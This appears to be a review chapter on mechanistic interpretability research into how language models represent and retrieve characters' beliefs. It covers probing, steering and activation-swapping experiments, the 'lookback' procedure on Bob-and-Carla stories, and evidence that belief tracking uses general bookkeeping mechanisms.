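In a causal intervention, researchers change the model's internal activity and check what happens to its answer. One method, steering, pushes the activity in a chosen direction. Another, an interchange, replaces part of the activity with the corresponding part from when the model read a different story. Interchanges can be especially informative because a hypothesis about the model's procedure may predict exactly which new answer it should give, and random damage is unlikely to produce that answer repeatedly.

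### An early attempt to change a character's belief

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes and steering on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained probes to predict whether it was true according to Noor and according to an observer who knows everything. In Mistral, probes on many attention heads could predict the observer's view. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's view, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80 per cent accuracy.

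In Zhu and colleagues' probes, the observer's view is also what the story presents as fact. The probes therefore separate a character's belief from the facts of the story, but they don't show that the model represents itself as a second believer. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless took the observer's view to be the model's own belief, and *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly treats the result as a distinction between self and other.

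Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads they had selected using the probes. The table gives the percentage of questions about the character's belief that each model answered correctly, and the percentage of stories for which it got both versions right.

| Model and direction of steering | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
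| Mistral, towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, towards "false for the observer" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, towards both at once | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, towards both at once | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The last column is the most informative because the right answer differs between the two versions. Mistral became much better at telling the versions apart, but DeepSeek did not, even though its false-belief score rose by 27 points. DeepSeek got exactly one version right in 61 per cent of stories, up from 46 per cent, which is what happens when a model gives the same answer whether or not the character saw the swap. Steering seems to have pushed DeepSeek towards the outdated belief in general.

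Zhu and colleagues also took the direction they had found with belief questions and applied it to questions about what the character would do, which raised Mistral's false-belief score from 30 to 40 per cent. These experiments were an early sign that the activity affects answers, but they did not show how a model works out what a character believes. Both models are very old by the standards of late 2026.

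### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a language model tracks beliefs in a very simple kind of story. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Under the prompt's instructions, characters have beliefs only about what they do or can observe, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown". Bob therefore believes the bottle contains beer and has no belief about the cup.

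The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further tests on the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. These models answered between 88 and 97 per cent of such questions correctly. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the procedure appears to run as follows:

1. The model labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
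2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle. At "coffee", it stores those for Carla and the cup.
3. When it reads the question, it copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the last position before the answer.
4. Attention heads at that position look back for the drink with matching labels, and retrieve the label "first drink".
5. A second lookup uses this label to fetch the word "beer".

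Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a lookback. They suggest that models learn this method because the story comes before the question. Storing labels beside each fact lets a model find whichever fact the question later requires.

Attention makes the matching possible. A head at the last position t gives an earlier position s a weight proportional to

exp(q · k / √d)

where q is computed from the activity at t, k from the activity at s, and d is the length of each list. In a toy version, the first two entries stand for Bob and Carla and the last two for the bottle and the cup. Beer then has the labels (1, 0, 1, 0) and coffee has (0, 1, 0, 1). A question about Bob and the bottle gives q = (1, 0, 1, 0), and the product is 2 for beer and 0 for coffee. A question about Bob and the cup gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and the product is 1 for both. Neither drink matches fully, so the answer should be "unknown".

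### Swapping the labels

Prakash and colleagues tested this account with 80 pairs of stories per experiment, all of which the model answered correctly. Suppose the question about the first story is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". In the second story, Carla and her cup come first, and she fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the model's activity from the last position in the second story into the same position in the first.

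When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the model had already fetched the word itself by then. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is the wrong answer to the original question and does not appear in the second story. On this account, this happens because the copied activity holds the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

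The table shows the other main interventions on Llama-3-70B.

| Activity that the researchers replaced | Layers where it worked | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both drink words, using the same words from a story with the two sentences reversed | 33–38 | to the other drink |
| Names and objects, with the drink words' activity held fixed | 20–34 | to the other drink |
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 | from "unknown" to the drink |
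| The question and answer positions | after 31 | from "unknown" to the drink |
| That sentence and those positions together | after 10 | from "unknown" to the drink |

In a control for the second row, the researchers also let the drink words' activity update, so the labels in the question and the story changed together and still matched. If the account is right, the answer should then stay the same, and it mostly did.

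The last three rows come from stories with an extra sentence, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions," so Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model attaches a marker to this sentence, and another lookup uses the marker to retrieve something about Carla. Replacing the sentence alone stops working after layer 23, and replacing the later positions alone works only after layer 31, which suggests that the lookup happens between those layers.

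They suspect it retrieves Carla's label. In the toy version, adding her label to the question about Bob and the cup gives (1, 1, 0, 1). The product is now 1 for beer and 2 for coffee, so the model would answer "coffee".

But this part of the account is the least certain and the most relevant to perspective taking. With only two characters, the model may be treating "Bob can observe Carla" as simply "use the other person's facts too". A third character would separate these possibilities, but none of the three models reliably solved three-character stories in which some characters could see others. The prompt also states the rule that people know what they observe, so the model doesn't have to supply it. Because nobody changes a drink after it has been poured, the characters may not know some facts, but they never hold false beliefs about them.

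### Who knows what, or which fact goes with which name

The procedure does much of what perspective taking requires. It keeps Bob's information separate from Carla's, and changing what Bob can see changes the answer about Bob. The interventions also show that the answer depends on these links, which an agent would not need if it assumed everyone knew the whole story.

On the other hand, nothing in the labels is specific to minds. Earlier researchers had found similar labels in models that were reading sentences such as "The cup is blue and the bowl is green." Prakash and colleagues themselves think that lookbacks support reasoning about text in general. The procedure might therefore work equally well on a story about two ledgers:

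| Story about people | Story about ledgers |
|---|---|
| Bob fills the bottle with beer. | The north ledger lists the bottle as beer. |
| Carla fills the cup with coffee. | The south ledger lists the cup as coffee. |
| Bob can observe Carla's actions. | The north ledger copies the south ledger's entries. |
| What does Bob believe the cup contains? | What does the north ledger list for the cup? |

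This resembles the photograph test that Bloom and German used to question what the false-belief task measures in children. An experimenter could find the model's internal activity that represents "Bob can observe Carla" and replace it with the activity for "the north ledger copies the south ledger's entries". If the answer about Bob still changed from "unknown" to "coffee" as reliably as before, the model would be using a general mechanism for tracking information, even for the step from seeing to knowing. If some component affected the answers about Bob but not those about the ledgers, the model would have a mechanism specific to people.

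A failed swap between people and ledgers would need careful interpretation, though. When Prakash and colleagues looked for the same procedure in BigToM's stories, they found similar steps in similar layers, but the labels occupied different parts of the model's activity. Both sets of stories involve people, so a swap could fail for reasons other than the change from people to ledgers. The experimenter would therefore have to compare the failed swap with a swap between two differently worded stories about people.

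The closest thing to this control so far favours bookkeeping. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave three small models sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions put the second colour in someone's belief, in the past or in a hypothetical situation. The researchers trained an intervention to control the answer for one kind of sentence, then applied it unchanged to the others. They scored the result as

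(success on other kinds − success by chance) / (success on the original kind − success by chance)

where chance is the success of a random intervention of the same size. The three models averaged 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89, and the researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the standard for a shared mechanism. Beliefs were no more separate from hypotheticals than from other kinds of sentence.

Their other paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), looks more closely at belief in somewhat larger models. After a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," one component seems to hold a colour and another, at the end of the question, seems to select which colour to report. An intervention trained to change the colour in answers about Anna's belief was 89 to 95 per cent as effective on answers about reality, so the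 component that holds the colour is not specific to belief.

In one model, a probe of the activity at a colour word could perfectly distinguish whether that colour came from Anna's belief or from reality. But the selecting component, not the part of that activity that controlled the reported colour, chose between the two, so the probe alone would have been misleading. When Steele and colleagues copied the selecting component from a question about a different object in a different colour, the answer changed every time to the colour Anna believed in the current story, rather than the copied story's colour. Removing the component from OLMo-2-7B, an openly available model, reduced correct answers about belief from 96 per cent to zero.

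*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that looks for mechanisms inside other models, reports separate attention heads for world knowledge, personal belief and attributed belief. Disabling these heads confirmed that they had different roles. But Steele and colleagues also found that separate heads output an object's real colour and its colour in a painting, so the separate belief heads are weaker evidence of a mechanism specific to modelling minds than they seem.

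The results so far do not show whether a model can infer a belief from what someone has seen. The painting experiments used models of about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and stated each belief outright. In the second paper, models of that size could not make this inference reliably, but models with 7 billion parameters could. These models were given a story in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carla sees Anna but not Ben, and had to complete "Carla thinks the cup is". Changing which painter Carla saw changed the answer in about 99 per cent of cases. But a model could succeed by finding the name after "sees" and reporting that person's colour, and Steele and colleagues did not locate the part of the network that does this.

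The evidence so far favors general bookkeeping as the explanation of how models store and retrieve beliefs, but it doesn't settle how they infer what someone believes from what that person saw. Bookkeeping can still represent who knows what. A host may use the same memory to keep track of her guests' coats and their secrets, and she still knows who has heard which secret. It matters more whether the stored belief affects everything it should. If an experimenter changes the model's record so that Bob knows about the coffee, the model should also change its predictions of what Bob will say, which cup he will pick up and whether he needs to be told.

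There is some reason to doubt that it would. In a task that didn't involve characters' beliefs, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that assigned blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. One intervention changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. Another changed who received it every time but changed the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The two were less separate in a second model, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49 per cent of cases. If beliefs work similarly, a model could correctly report that Mary is unaware of the mould and still predict her behaviour from other information.

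The lookback account suggests another possible reason for that gap. The question "What does Bob believe?" contains the name that starts the model's search. A request to draft an email to Bob does not mention his beliefs, so the model may never look them up. In the experiments by Steele and colleagues, the models usually completed "The cup is" with the real colour, and reported Anna's belief only when the wording required it.

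### Different wording, larger models and more natural stories

Small changes in wording can disturb these representations. Steele and colleagues describe 2024 work by Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that belief representations were clearly structured but brittle when the prompt varied. Editing the model's internal activity could correct some of the resulting errors. In the experiments with paintings and beliefs, probes recovered the second colour with 89 to 95 per cent accuracy when each kind of sentence had fixed wording and 69 to 84 per cent when it varied, still far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

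When a story contained two objects, the model's activity at the later mention of one object carried only slightly more information about that object's colours than about the other's. Adding about 16 sentences of filler removed even that difference. The model may still be able to answer by looking back at the original sentence, but a researcher who probed only the later mention would wrongly conclude that it had lost track.

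Interventions also have problems. Steele and colleagues first tried steering one model in a direction calculated from average activity, and the answer changed 48 per cent of the time. Twenty random directions changed it between 16 and 58 per cent of the time, so the calculated direction was no better than chance. Zhu and colleagues' random directions had little effect, which makes their result on Mistral more convincing. Trained interventions carry a different risk. With a flexible enough method of matching a network's activity to a procedure, a researcher can make almost any network appear to follow almost any procedure. Prakash and colleagues avoid much of this problem by swapping the whole activity at a position, which requires no training.

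The procedure extends beyond one model. The same swaps gave similar results in the 405-billion-parameter Llama and in Qwen2.5-14B, a different company's model. Qwen also used the procedure for three characters who could not see one another. The evidence from more natural stories is thinner. When the researchers replaced the sentence about what the character saw in BigToM's stories, which include false beliefs, Llama-3-70B's answers changed as predicted. But Prakash and colleagues could not repeat all their experiments on these stories, because changing one event often makes the rest of a natural story incoherent, and they call the results preliminary.

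Models available only through a company's servers, such as GPT-4o, are even harder to study. Steele and colleagues could test GPT-4o's answers, which had no errors on the painters, but could not examine its internal activity. Outside researchers' most detailed evidence is therefore about how models well behind the leading ones process stories a few sentences long.
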